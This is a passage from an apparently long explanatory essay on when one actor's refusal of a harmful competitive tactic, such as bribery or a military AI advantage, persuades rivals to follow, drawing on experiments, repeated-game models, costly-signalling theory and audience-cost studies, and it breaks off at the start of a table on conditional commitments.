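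Uninformed followers also gained by copying the leader. After a leader contributed, followers who did the same earned 91 pence on average, and those who kept their money earned 86. Copying was the better choice only because followers could not tell a 30-pence round from a 60-pence one. A follower who knew that the amount was 30 would have earned 10 pence more by keeping the money. An example that works this way may stop working once rivals learn the true value for themselves.

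Rivals are more likely to follow a refusal if they can see it, believe that the refuser knows more than they do about what refusing costs, and gain by matching it. If a long-established exporter publicly stops paying bribes, its rivals may conclude that the bribes were buying very little. They would learn nothing if it stopped quietly, and would win some of its contracts.

When a firm's owners refuse on religious grounds, their refusal gives rivals little evidence about whether honest bidding is profitable, because the owners would refuse anyway. But for the same reason, rivals can count on the firm to keep refusing, and in the assurance game that certainty lowers the threshold from 0.69 to 0.58. A principled refuser is therefore useful where rivals doubt one another, but a firm known for caring only about money is a better example where they doubt that anyone can afford to refuse.

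When a prominent actor doesn't refuse, seeing that can also discourage others from refusing. In the 30-pence rounds with informed followers, no follower contributed after seeing a leader decline to contribute. Followers contributed 27% of the time when they could not see the leader's choice, but only 9% when they could.

Matching can be worthwhile for reasons other than money. Huck and Rey-Biel (2006), in *Endogenous Leadership in Teams*, show in a model that leading by example benefits the whole team if its members dislike differences in effort. A visible expense can also help when players mainly need reassurance about each other's plans. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, had more than 600 people play a repeated stag hunt in pairs. In each round, before choosing between a joint task and a safe solo one, both players could pay to make the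 joint task more valuable for the rest of the match. The payment was wasted unless both then chose the joint task. Players invested less than would have been best for the pair, and only 43% of matches were fully efficient, but there was evidence that investing signalled an intention to choose the joint task.

### When one adopter can spoil the result

In the five-firm example, each extra refusal helps a little. Other contests are what economists call *weak-link games*, in which the least effort anyone makes determines what everyone gets. For example, if neighbours each build a stretch of an island's dyke, the lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected.

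The classic experiment is in Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Players who could not talk to one another each chose a number from 1 to 7. In a later version with slightly lower payoffs, everyone earned 90 cents if all chose 7 and 30 cents if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents. Once a group has settled on 7, nobody gains by choosing a lower number, so the only reason to do so is fear that somebody else will.

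That fear was enough. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Of 14 fixed pairs, 12 reached the best outcome. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of this and later experiments by group size:

| Group size | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five |
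|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters so much because one doubtful member is enough to ruin the outcome. With these payoffs, a player deciding between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will too. A single partner must therefore be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while 14 others who decide independently must each be about 95% likely to. If one of the 14 makes a binding commitment to choose 7, the other 13 must still each be about 95% likely to do the same. A lone commitment that could tip five firms therefore has almost no effect in a large weak-link game.

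Weber found a way round the problem by letting only two students in each group of 12 play at first, then adding the others on a schedule that everyone knew. When the newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, several groups reached 12 members with a lowest choice above 1, and some of those kept it at 7. No group did this when the newcomers had not seen the results, and neither did any of the five groups that started with all 12 students. This suggests that refusers in such a contest should begin with two or three people who trust each other, then admit others slowly and let them see the group's record.

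The players could also change what they commit to. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows in theory that binding rules can overcome the lack of trust if each player commits to matching the lowest effort among the others. A player bound by this rule never makes more effort than any other player.

### A committed quarter

A minority that never gives way can sometimes start a change in a large group's habits. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members drawn at random saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then sent in confederates who always used a different one.

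The experiment used five pairs of groups. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and between 25% and 31% of the other. In the groups below 25%, an average of 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name by the end. In the others, at least 72% took it up. In one pair, the group that took up the new name had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

A committed quarter of the group can win over the rest because people judge by their recent encounters. In the researchers' model, each player remembers about 12 rounds and picks the name most likely to match their partner's. When a quarter of partners are confederates, the chance that they make up more than half of someone's last 12 partners is only 1% or 2%. But over many rounds this happens to somebody, who then spreads the new name too. With too few confederates, converts return to the old name before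 there are enough of them to win over the rest. The threshold is lower when players have shorter memories, and it stays well below half even when their memories are very long.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure, and it should not be expected to hold for tactics that are costly to refuse. In their naming experiment, either name works equally well once people share it, but a firm that stops paying bribes loses business until its rivals stop too. In the five-firm example, two committed firms make up 40% of the market, but a firm that expects the remaining two to use the tactic will still use it. Three firms, or 60%, must commit before such a firm refuses.

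### From students to firms and states

The shares of conditional cooperators are a poor guide to how many firms or states would follow a rival's refusal. The students took home an average of £11.52 in Nottingham and about $21 in Zurich, and they didn't face risks such as bankruptcy or invasion. The Honduran results suggest that conditional cooperation isn't limited to students, but a company's directors answer to its owners and a government answers to voters, and neither can easily match a rival's restraint just because it seems fair.

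The findings about information and group size should generalize better, since they depend on what players expect to gain rather than on how generous they feel. Real rivals are also unequal, so a firm with half the market may matter as much as several of the equal firms in the example. A contest between two or three great powers resembles the small groups more than the large ones.

The biggest difference is that experimenters hand out the payoff table, while firms and states have to guess which game they are in. Consider a firm that thinks it is probably in the assurance version but might be in the prisoner's dilemma. If all four rivals are certain to refuse, refusing gains it 1 in the assurance version and loses it 2 in the dilemma, so it will refuse only if it puts the chance of the dilemma at one third or less. With three certain refusers, the gain in the assurance version is only 0.2,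 and the chance of the dilemma must be no more than one in eleven. If rivals have these doubts, a refuser may achieve more by opening its accounts to show that a firm can manage without the tactic than by making its own commitment firmer.

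## Can repeated dealings sustain restraint when some never join?

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the five-firm example, one firm's commitment doesn't persuade the others to refuse. But real rivals usually meet again, so a firm has to consider how its competitors will react next year to what it does now. Green and Porter (1984) report in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* that the economist James Friedman had already shown how firms can use these reactions to enforce restraint. Each firm holds back as long as the others do, and if any firm seems to have cheated, they all return to competing permanently.

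### The threat to go back to the tactic

If all five firms refuse, each gets 2 a year. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2 ÷ (1 − δ). A firm that cheats gets 4 in the first year, while the other four still refuse, and 0 in every later year. Refusing is at least as good if

2 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is credible, because once every firm expects the others to adopt the tactic, a firm that refuses alone only loses 2.

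Now suppose one firm will always adopt the tactic and the other four know it. The four can agree to ignore that firm and return to the tactic only if one of them cheats. Each gets 4 − 3 = 1 a year from refusing, while a firm that cheats gets 3 once. The condition becomes 1 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 2/3.

With two permanent adopters, the remaining three firms each get 0 a year by refusing the tactic, while a firm that cheats gets 2 in the first year and 0 afterwards. No discount factor below 1 makes refusing worthwhile. A coalition of three only breaks even, so these firms would lose nothing if their restraint collapsed, and the threat of collapse can't deter them from cheating.

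In general, *k* refusers get *k* − 3 each and a cheat gets *k* − 1, so the condition is δ ≥ 2 ÷ (*k* − 1). In a market of ten such firms with four permanent adopters, the six refusers would need a discount factor of only 0.4. Restraint therefore depends on how far the number of willing refusers exceeds the break-even coalition, not on how many firms stay out.

Restraint is easier to sustain in the assurance version. One permanent adopter makes no difference, since a firm that sees three others refuse prefers to refuse. With two permanent adopters, each of the other three firms would earn more in a single year by cheating (2) than by refusing (1.4), but the threat deters them if 1.4 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 2, which requires a discount factor of only 0.3.

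In the prisoner's dilemma with one permanent adopter, that firm earns 4 a year while the refusers earn 1, so each refuser would like to pass for a firm that was never going to join. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this problem in large groups whose members are anonymous. If the group probably contains some players who always defect, one more defector hardly changes what everyone else sees. Rational players then do better by behaving like the "bad apples", and as the group grows, almost everyone defects, however patient they are. Five firms that know each other can avoid this by agreeing in advance whose conduct they will disregard.

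### When cheating stays hidden

So far, a cheat has had only one year before the others reacted. If cheating stays hidden for *L* years, a firm that cheats on four refusers gets 4 in each of them, worth 4 × (1 − δ^L) ÷ (1 − δ) in total. This is no more than the 2 ÷ (1 − δ) from refusing if

δ^L ≥ 1/2.

The same steps with one permanent adopter give δ^L ≥ 2/3. The lowest discount factors that sustain restraint are then:

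| Firms that always adopt | Cheating hidden for 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2 | none below 1 | none below 1 | none below 1 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint among five firms can survive even if a breach stays hidden for up to six years, but the limit falls to three years if only four firms hold back and a fifth always uses the tactic. Breaches stay hidden longest when the tactic leaves no public trace, as with a bribe paid through a middleman or an AI capability that its developer keeps secret. Better inspection can therefore make up for impatience by shortening these delays, although it can't help three firms that would lose nothing if restraint collapsed.

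### Breakdowns that nobody caused

Rivals often can't observe cheating and have to infer it from results. Green and Porter studied a cartel whose members agree to limit output. The tactic here is producing more than agreed, which harms the cartel, though customers would welcome it. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that somebody has cheated or that demand was weak.

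The firms in the model agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then return to restraint. In equilibrium, no firm cheats, and the firms know this, but weak demand still sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. They carry out the punishment anyway because each of them would start to overproduce if low prices were forgiven.

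Suppose the five firms in the bribery example rely on a yearly corruption survey. The result is bad one year in ten when all five refuse to bribe and one year in two when one of them cheats. At a discount factor of 0.9, returning to bribery for five years after a bad survey is enough to deter cheating, but four is not. Restraint is then worth 14.6 to each firm in today's terms, instead of the 20 it would be worth if they could see one another's conduct. They also pay bribes about a third of the time, even though none has ever broken the agreement. If one firm always pays bribes and the survey is no more informative than before, even a permanent return to bribery won't deter the other four from cheating.

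Green and Porter suggest that American rail freight companies in the 1880s behaved much like their model. Estimates for that cartel imply roughly one breakdown a year, lasting about ten weeks. Economists had usually interpreted such price wars as signs that a cartel was failing, but in this model they sustain it. A return to the tactic is therefore weak evidence that anyone cheated, or that restraint has ended for good. Porter also found that such a cartel does best by restricting output less than a monopolist would, because its members are then less tempted to cheat and punishments can be fewer or shorter. Refusers who can't monitor each other well might likewise do better with a less strict limit on the tactic.

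### Punishing only the adopter

When everyone goes back to the tactic, the refusers punish themselves along with the cheat. Suppose instead they can impose a penalty *F* on the cheat alone the following year, perhaps by shutting it out of joint contracts. The cheat gains 2 now and loses *F* a year later, so cheating brings no net gain if δ*F* ≥ 2. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 2.23 is enough.

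This condition does not depend on the number of other refusers, so a targeted penalty can sustain restraint among three firms alongside two permanent adopters, a case where the threat of general reversion fails completely. The refusers also keep the benefits of their own restraint while they punish. However, they must be willing to impose the penalty, which may be hard if excluding the cheat means losing a valuable partner.

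In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) extended their earlier analysis to large groups whose members can recognise one another. They found that cooperation can survive a few permanent defectors only if the group can push a defector's payoff below the average for the whole population. Rewards for contributors can't do this, because the money comes from other members. The average doesn't rise, and a person who neither contributes nor pays still comes out ahead. Compulsory fines can work. Refusing to help known defectors in one-to-one dealings can also work, unless each act of help benefits everybody else so much that defectors do well anyway. These results are about large populations, so they don't rule out rewards among five firms.

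Often no targeted penalty is available. Green and Porter's firms sell identical goods at a common price, so they could not single out a member they suspected. In other contests, the refusers know who the adopter is but can retaliate only by using the tactic themselves, which harms everyone. A penalty is also useless against an adopter that needs nothing from the refusers. In the five-firm market, every refusal is worth 1 to the adopters too, and the refusers cannot withhold that benefit from them.

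### A small chance of commitment

People in experiments often cooperate for many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma even when they know when it will end, although the threat of reversion seems to fail in that case. In theory, both players defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have nothing to protect in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning leads back to defection in the first.

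*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how a small doubt about one player can sustain cooperation over a fixed number of rounds. In its main model, Column thinks there is a small chance that Row can only play *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then copying Column's previous move. If a rational Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns that Row was free to choose, and neither cooperates again. With many rounds left, Row would lose far more from that than it could gain from a single defection, so it plays tit-for-tat too. Column knows that Row is probably pretending, but still gains by cooperating.

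The doubt does not have to grow with the length of the game. Suppose each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If Column thinks there is a 10% chance that the other player is playing tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which neither player defects until at most 73 rounds remain, whether the game lasts 100 or 10,000 rounds. At 1%, the limit is 703 rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last longer. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

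But the kind of commitment matters. A tit-for-tat player rewards cooperation and punishes defection. If the only doubt is instead whether one player enjoys mutual cooperation, Kreps and colleagues find that both players defect throughout. If each player has this doubt about the other, cooperation can survive but isn't guaranteed.

### What a patient refuser can gain

A firm that refuses the tactic also builds a record that outsiders, such as lenders or recruits, can judge. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who meets a succession of opponents, each of whom plays only once. These opponents may think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to be committed to. If they do, and the long-lived player is patient enough, it can do almost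 as well as if it were committed.

Wolitzky (2024) gives a short proof of the theorem in the lecture notes *Lecture 9*, based on how often opponents can be surprised. Suppose a firm approaches a new lender every year. Each lender knows the firm's record and will lend only if it thinks the firm is at least 50% likely to turn down bribes that year. Lenders initially think there is a 1% chance that the firm refuses on principle. Each time the firm refuses when a lender thought this less than 50% likely, the estimated chance that it refuses on principle at least doubles. That estimate can double six times, from 1% to 64%, but not a seventh, so at most six lenders will turn away a firm that always refuses.

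Those years can still be too expensive. If refusing costs the firm 2 a year and a loan is worth 3, the firm may lose 2 a year for six years and gain 1 a year after that. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the firm's discount factor is at least 0.935. A discount factor of 0.97 would be high enough, but a 5% chance of bankruptcy each year would reduce it to an effective 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92, which is too low. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that Levine and Fudenberg's result relies on the long-lived player expecting to play for a very long time. Refusing a profitable tactic may shorten the time a firm can expect to survive.

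The firm's rivals are harder to influence through reputation than its lenders. In the five-firm prisoner's dilemma, a rival that looks only at this year's profit adopts the tactic whatever the firm does, so the firm would do best to be known for adopting it too. Wolitzky explains that a rival that thinks ahead may believe the firm will keep refusing under current conditions, yet fear that it will change course as soon as the rival responds. The seminar abstract *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* reports that having several long-lived opponents can severely restrict even a very patient player's ability to build a reputation.

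### Why reputations wear out

A reputation that is worth building may not last. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied a long-lived player facing short-lived opponents who see its actions only through noisy signals. If the player isn't committed and would gain by cheating in a single round, the opponents eventually learn that it isn't committed.

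A good reputation can tempt a firm to cheat, because one bad sign does little to damage it. Suppose a bad sign appears 10% of the time when a firm refuses bribes and 50% of the time when it pays them. A customer who is 50% sure that the firm is principled, and expects an unprincipled firm to pay bribes, becomes only 17% sure after a bad sign. A customer who starts out 99% sure is still 95% sure afterwards. An unprincipled firm with an excellent record therefore cheats occasionally, and over many years the bad signs add up until customers work out that it is unprincipled.

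This doesn't contradict the finding that patient players profit from a reputation, because the profit comes mainly in the earlier years and the decay may take a very long time. If customers could observe the firm's conduct perfectly, a single bribe would expose it, and fear of exposure could preserve its reputation indefinitely. Cripps and colleagues suggest that when monitoring is noisy, a lasting reputation needs something that keeps customers unsure what kind of firm they are dealing with. For example, the firm might change owners from time to time, giving each new owner a reason to prove itself to customers.

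### When rivals know that a firm will never retaliate

None of these results shows that a firm gains by being known to refuse whatever its rivals do. In the five-firm prisoner's dilemma, such a reputation weakens the threat that keeps the others in line. Suppose one firm will always refuse and the other four refuse only while everyone does. If one of the four cheats, it gets 4 in the first year. The rest of the four then go back to the tactic, but the fifth firm keeps refusing, so the cheat still gets 1 a year instead of 0. Refusing is at least as good if

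2 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/3.

This is the same discount factor the firms need when one always adopts the tactic. With two unconditional refusers, a cheat would get 2 a year after the collapse, the same as before, so the other three could not sustain restraint at any discount factor below 1. The unconditional refusers would lose 1 each year while their rivals gained 2. A firm can avoid weakening the threat by making its refusal conditional on what the others do.

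## What makes a promise of restraint believable?

A promise to refuse a tactic, conditional or not, influences rivals only if they believe it, and they may need to be very sure. In the assurance version of the five-firm example, suppose a firm thinks three of its rivals are each 60% likely to refuse bribes, and the fourth has promised to refuse. The firm does better by refusing if it expects at least 2.75 refusals from its rivals. It expects 1.8 from the first three, so it must be at least 95% sure that the fourth will keep its promise.

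A bare promise is rarely believable, because a firm that intends to go on bribing gains as much from promising as an honest one does. Rivals cannot see a firm's *type*, meaning its hidden motives. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little gives one reason why people might still listen to someone trying to influence them, which is that some messages are easier to send for those with favourable information.

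### A price that only the sincere will pay

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an act can reveal a hidden trait of the person who takes it. His example was education, which he assumed did nothing for a worker's productivity. Employers could still infer ability from a degree if less able workers found it too burdensome to earn one.

A firm that promises not to bribe might open its contracts to outside inspectors. Suppose this costs a sincere firm 4 in paperwork and an opportunist 12, because the opportunist also loses its corrupt deals. If being believed is worth 10, the sincere firm gains 6 by letting the inspectors in, while the opportunist would lose 2. Only the sincere firm does it, so anyone who sees the inspectors knows which type they are dealing with. The condition for this is

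cost to a sincere firm < value of being believed < cost to an opportunist.

If being believed is worth 100 instead, an opportunist gains 88 by copying, so sincere and opportunistic firms both let the inspectors in. An observer who thought the firm was 40% likely to be sincere will still think so after it admits them. Even once observers realise this, an opportunist still gains by copying, provided that being 40% believed is worth 40.

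At a value of 20, the signal is partly informative. If every opportunist copied it, belief would stay at 40%, which is worth 8, less than the signal's cost of 12. If none did, observers would trust the signal completely, and an opportunist could gain 8 by copying it. In equilibrium, four in nine opportunists copy the signal, which then raises belief to 60%. That is worth 12, the same as the signal's cost.

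A larger prize therefore calls for a costlier signal. If inspections nine times as thorough cost a sincere firm 36 and an opportunist 108, they again separate the two types when being believed is worth 100. But an opportunist may value trust more because it plans to exploit that trust. If trust is worth 100 to a sincere firm and 400 to an opportunist, the signal must cost the opportunist more than four times as much as the sincere firm. Inspections that cost the opportunist only three times as much will fail, however thorough they are.

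### Four ways to make a signal costly

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a national leader can make a signal costly. Leaders *sink costs* when they bear a cost now whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. They *tie their hands* when they create a cost they will bear only if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning.

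Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. They then lose nothing unless they break their word, but they make war more likely. Someone who promises restraint runs a similar risk, since they may have to keep refusing a tactic after rivals start to exploit the refusal.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. A sender can show what it already wanted to do by sinking costs, or change what it will want to do by tying its hands. In the five-firm prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 2 a year by paying bribes. If it has signed contracts that fine it 3 for each year it pays them, even an opportunist would refuse, so its rivals don't need to know whether it is honest.

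Many real signals are expensive to send and also change the sender's later incentives. Mobilising an army costs money, but it also makes victory more likely, so fighting becomes more attractive. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modelled both effects together and found that leaders could then bluff in equilibrium.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The other two combinations of these features give two more kinds, *installment costs* and *reducible costs*.

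| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct matter? | How a firm could back a promise not to bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | Now | No | Pay for a public investigation of its past deals |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who breaks the promise pays | Sign contracts that fine it for any bribe |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Bind itself to pay outside inspectors for ten years |
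| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, a sender who keeps the promise recovers the money | Leave a deposit that it gets back after ten honest years |

Quek's examples are about threats of war. A country that builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally pays a sunk cost for construction and installment costs for maintenance, which he estimates at about $260 million a year. A government that builds bomb shelters pays a reducible cost, because the shelters will save lives and money if it carries out its threat to fight.

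He tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatens war over territory, with a signal that cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Average rating | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
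| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low-cost signal was more convincing than a costless one only when the costs were reducible. With sinking costs and tying hands, credibility rose only when the cost was high. One explanation, suggested earlier by Fearon, is that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to bear the cost of a stronger one. The apparent rise for installment costs, from 4.00 to 4.35, could easily be due to chance.

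The rows are not comparable, because the wording alone made a large difference. A threat that cost nothing scored 3.11 in one experiment and 4.45 in another. The respondents also had nothing at stake. In an earlier experiment, Quek had people play a signalling game. Players with more reason to fight were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way equally often whether or not they saw the signal.

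### Do people punish a broken promise?

When a leader breaks a public commitment, voters may withdraw their support. Political scientists call this penalty an *audience cost*. It is hard to measure from history because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making the commitment.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments to test whether the public penalises leaders for empty threats. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out from the start, and in the other he threatened to use force and then backed down. No American troops fought in either version, so any extra disapproval in the second was a penalty for the empty threat. Respondents disapproved more in the second version, and the penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down. When they explained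 their disapproval, 72% said that he had said one thing and done another.

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies, including India, Nigeria and Japan. They found a penalty in every country, but the average was about half as large as in the original study.

*Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, provides closer evidence because it studies promises *not* to act. It begins with Abraham Lincoln, who promised in his 1861 inaugural address not to invade the Southern states and authorised an attack a few months later. In an experiment with 2,226 participants, a president who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it lost support, but less than one who made an empty threat. Presidents could reduce the loss by saying that new information had changed their minds, but this excuse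 helped less after a broken promise to stay out.

Such a penalty makes a promise credible only if rivals know about it. John F. Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis is a standard example of tying hands. But *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports that the historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) found that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not seriously consider American domestic politics. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that Khrushchev acted as if he did not understand the political damage that retreating would do to Kennedy. Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

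Quek suggests that other costs made Kennedy's threat more credible. Shortly before Khrushchev proposed a peaceful settlement, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Those preparations would have reduced the cost of a war, so they were a reducible-cost signal.

Takei and his co-authors tested whether people who are threatened recognise audience costs. They asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign leader had threatened an American military base and then backed down. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader had made no threat. The drop was about the same for a dictator as for an elected leader. This is some evidence against the objection from the Cuban crisis, but the survey asked people directly about the leader's popularity at home, while Khrushchev would have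 had to consider it without being asked.

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz showed that audience costs exist but did not compare them with the cost of going to war. A leader who would lose some popularity by backing down may still prefer that to fighting. Similarly, a firm that would gain 2 from bribery and lose 1 in sales to disappointed customers will still pay the bribe.

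### How large a concession has to be

A state can also try to show peaceful intentions by making a concession. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, who studied this approach, called it *reassurance*. The concession has to be large enough that an aggressor would not make it, but small enough that a peaceful state would survive if its rival took advantage.

Suppose a state has ten missile brigades and needs six to defend itself, so it can safely scrap up to four. If it were planning an attack, each brigade would be worth 4 to it, and persuading its rival to lower its guard would be worth 10. An aggressor would therefore scrap one or two brigades to win the rival's trust, but not three, because it would lose 12 to gain 10. A peaceful state can reassure its rival by scrapping three or four.

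If winning the rival's trust is worth 20 to an aggressor, it would scrap four brigades to do so, at a loss of 16. Only a cut of six would rule out an aggressor, but that would leave a peaceful state with four brigades when it needs six, so no cut is both safe and convincing. Matching cuts may solve this problem, because if the rival scraps brigades at the same time, the state needs fewer for its own defence and may be able to give up six.

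A firm that stops paying bribes only on its smallest contracts gives up so little that an opportunist would do the same. Stopping on all its contracts at once sends a much clearer signal, but the firm may not survive if its rivals keep paying bribes.

### When power or leadership changes

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a hard case for all these methods. As in Schelling's example of the frightened rival, a country might attack the United States if the United States seemed close to developing AI that could overpower any other state. The United States could make this less likely by showing that it would not use such an advantage to threaten the rival's survival. The tactic it would refuse is this use of powerful AI, not its development.

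One difficulty is what Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem. Suppose a state would gain 30 by breaking its promise today but lose 50 in trade and alliances, so it keeps its promise. If it later becomes dominant, it may gain 500 by breaking the promise and lose only 5, because it needs its allies less. An opportunist who foresees this will make the promise now, keep it for years and break it once it is dominant. Rivals learn little from those years of good conduct, because even an opportunist had no reason to break the promise during them.

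Sunk and installment costs do little to make a promise of restraint believable, since they are the same whatever the state does with its power. Patell and Guest also argue that an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, because it would then have a chance to dominate its rivals. It is therefore willing to bear signalling costs at least as high as a restrained state would.

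Tied hands could work if the penalty were large enough, but voters may not want to punish a leader who strengthens the country by breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. But the deposit would have to be worth more than the country could gain by dominating its rivals, and such an arrangement has few precedents.

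A more drastic option is to make breaking the promise impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable. A rival would also need to check the systems it knew about and be confident that there were no secret ones.

Patell and Guest call their other difficulty the *type shift* problem. A state may be sincere when it makes a promise and change its mind later, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. Suppose an excellent signal leaves rivals 95% sure that the present leaders are sincere. Each year there is a 10% chance that new leaders take over, and they are as likely to be opportunists as not. After five years, rivals can be only 77% sure that whoever is in charge is sincere, and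 after ten years only 66%.

A promise about the distant future has to hold under leaders who are not yet known. Regular diplomacy can provide fresh evidence about current leaders, though they can easily say things they don't mean. A penalty that binds successors can do more, as long as they can't easily cancel it. Turnover therefore makes a promise harder to believe here, whereas in the earlier discussion of reputation, a new owner's need to prove itself could help keep a firm honest.

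These difficulties would matter less if rivals were uncertain about the threat itself. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give any country such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance of disaster. If the rival would attack only when that chance was above 8%, the United States could prevent an attack without proving itself harmless, by persuading the rival that the last figure was 30%, which would lower the total to 7.5%.

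### Restraint that costs the sender little

A signal also reveals little if the sender gains from it in other ways. In the inspection example, the signal worked because it cost an opportunist 12 when being believed was worth 10. If the inspections also attract new business worth 5 from cautious customers, the opportunist's net cost falls to 7, and it will copy the signal.

A firm that wins many contracts through bribery loses a lot when it stops, but one that its rivals always outbid may lose almost nothing. A call for everyone to stop is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity from a firm that is falling behind than from the market leader. Governments can face the same suspicion. When Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States kept its nuclear ones, so other states had to judge how much he was giving up.

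Restraint can be reliable even when it costs a firm nothing overall. If honest firms attract enough customers to make up for the contracts they lose, an opportunist will stay honest too, and rivals can predict its behaviour without knowing its motives. But they should expect the restraint to end if those customers leave. Rivals have better reason to expect a firm to keep refusing when that becomes expensive if they have already seen it accept losses.

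### Signals from AI developers

In 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked at signals about military AI, government signals about AI and democratic values, and how private companies develop and release large language models. The brief was an early attempt to sort possible signals by mechanism, but a signal can fit one of the four categories and still not meet Spence's condition.

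Their examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models. Competition has since made such commitments harder to keep, and at least one leading developer has loosened its own. This is to be expected if breaking a pledge hurts a developer less than falling behind does.

Licensing and registration requirements are listed as sunk costs. If the law imposes them on every developer, complying doesn't distinguish a sincere company from an opportunist, although lobbying for a strict rule might. Investing in testing facilities is voluntary, but it may also improve a company's products, so a company that cares only about sales could do it too.

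The brief lists investment in more interpretable models, whose workings are easier to understand, as a reducible cost. A developer may well recover that money if customers prefer such models. But it would recover the money even after breaking a promise of restraint, unless recovery depended on keeping the promise. A deposit that the developer would lose by breaking the promise fits Quek's definition better. His survey gives some support to signals of that kind, though its respondents judged only a threat of war.

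Examples of installment costs include tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres and continuing verification of AI systems. Rivals cannot yet rely heavily on such checks because the technology for verifying claims about AI systems is still relatively new, according to Patell and Guest. If it matures, it could be especially useful when leadership changes, because inspectors who keep returning can see what the new leaders do.

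## Should the line be unconditional or depend on what rivals do?

A firm that can make its promises believable still has to decide what to promise. It could refuse to pay bribes whatever its rivals do. Or it could make a *conditional commitment*, which is a promise to refuse only while certain others do the same, or only until a stated date or event.

| Form of refusal | What it does to rivals' incentives | What the refuser has to observe | How it fails |
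|---|---|---|---|
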